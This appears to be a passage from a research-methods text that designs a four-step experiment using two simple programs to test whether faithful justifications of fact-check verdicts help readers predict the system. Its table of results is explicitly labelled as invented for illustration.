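To measure how faithfulness affects readers, researchers would have to show them the same verdict with the same explanation and change only what had caused the verdict. They could use two simple programs instead of an LLM, so that they would know the cause for certain. One program compares the date in the claim with the date in the evidence. The other ignores the evidence and judges the claim by the record of the outlet that published it.

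The experiment would have four steps:

1. Researchers choose claims on which the two programs give the same verdict, including some on which both are wrong.
2. They write two justifications for each verdict, one citing the date in S1 and one citing the outlet's record. Both are accurate about what they cite.
3. They randomly assign each reader to one program and one kind of justification, which makes four groups. Readers judge the claims and rate their trust in the system.
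4. Readers then see new claims on which the programs disagree, such as a correct date from an outlet with a bad record. They get no justification or feedback, and predict whether the system will answer Supported or Refuted.

Two groups that read the same justification would see identical screens in the third step, so their trust could differ only by chance. Any effect of faithfulness has to appear in the predictions. The table gives invented results for the share of verdicts that readers predict correctly:

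| What determines the verdict | Justification cites the date | Justification cites the outlet |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 80% (faithful) | 30% (unfaithful) |
| The outlet | 20% (unfaithful) | 70% (faithful) |

The average is 75% for the faithful groups and 25% for the unfaithful ones. Every program and justification appears once in each condition, so the difference can't come from one program being easier to predict or one justification being more persuasive.

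The result isn't guaranteed. If readers ignored the justifications and assumed 60% of the time that the system relied on the date, the figures within each row would be equal, at 60% in one row and 40% in the other. The faithful and unfaithful groups would each average 50%, so faithfulness would have made no difference to what readers expected of the system.

Researchers could also ask readers which of the new verdicts they would recheck, since someone who wrongly thinks the system compares dates may recheck the wrong claims. In another version, researchers could tell readers after each new claim whether the verdict was right, and count how many errors readers see before they stop believing an unfaithful justification.
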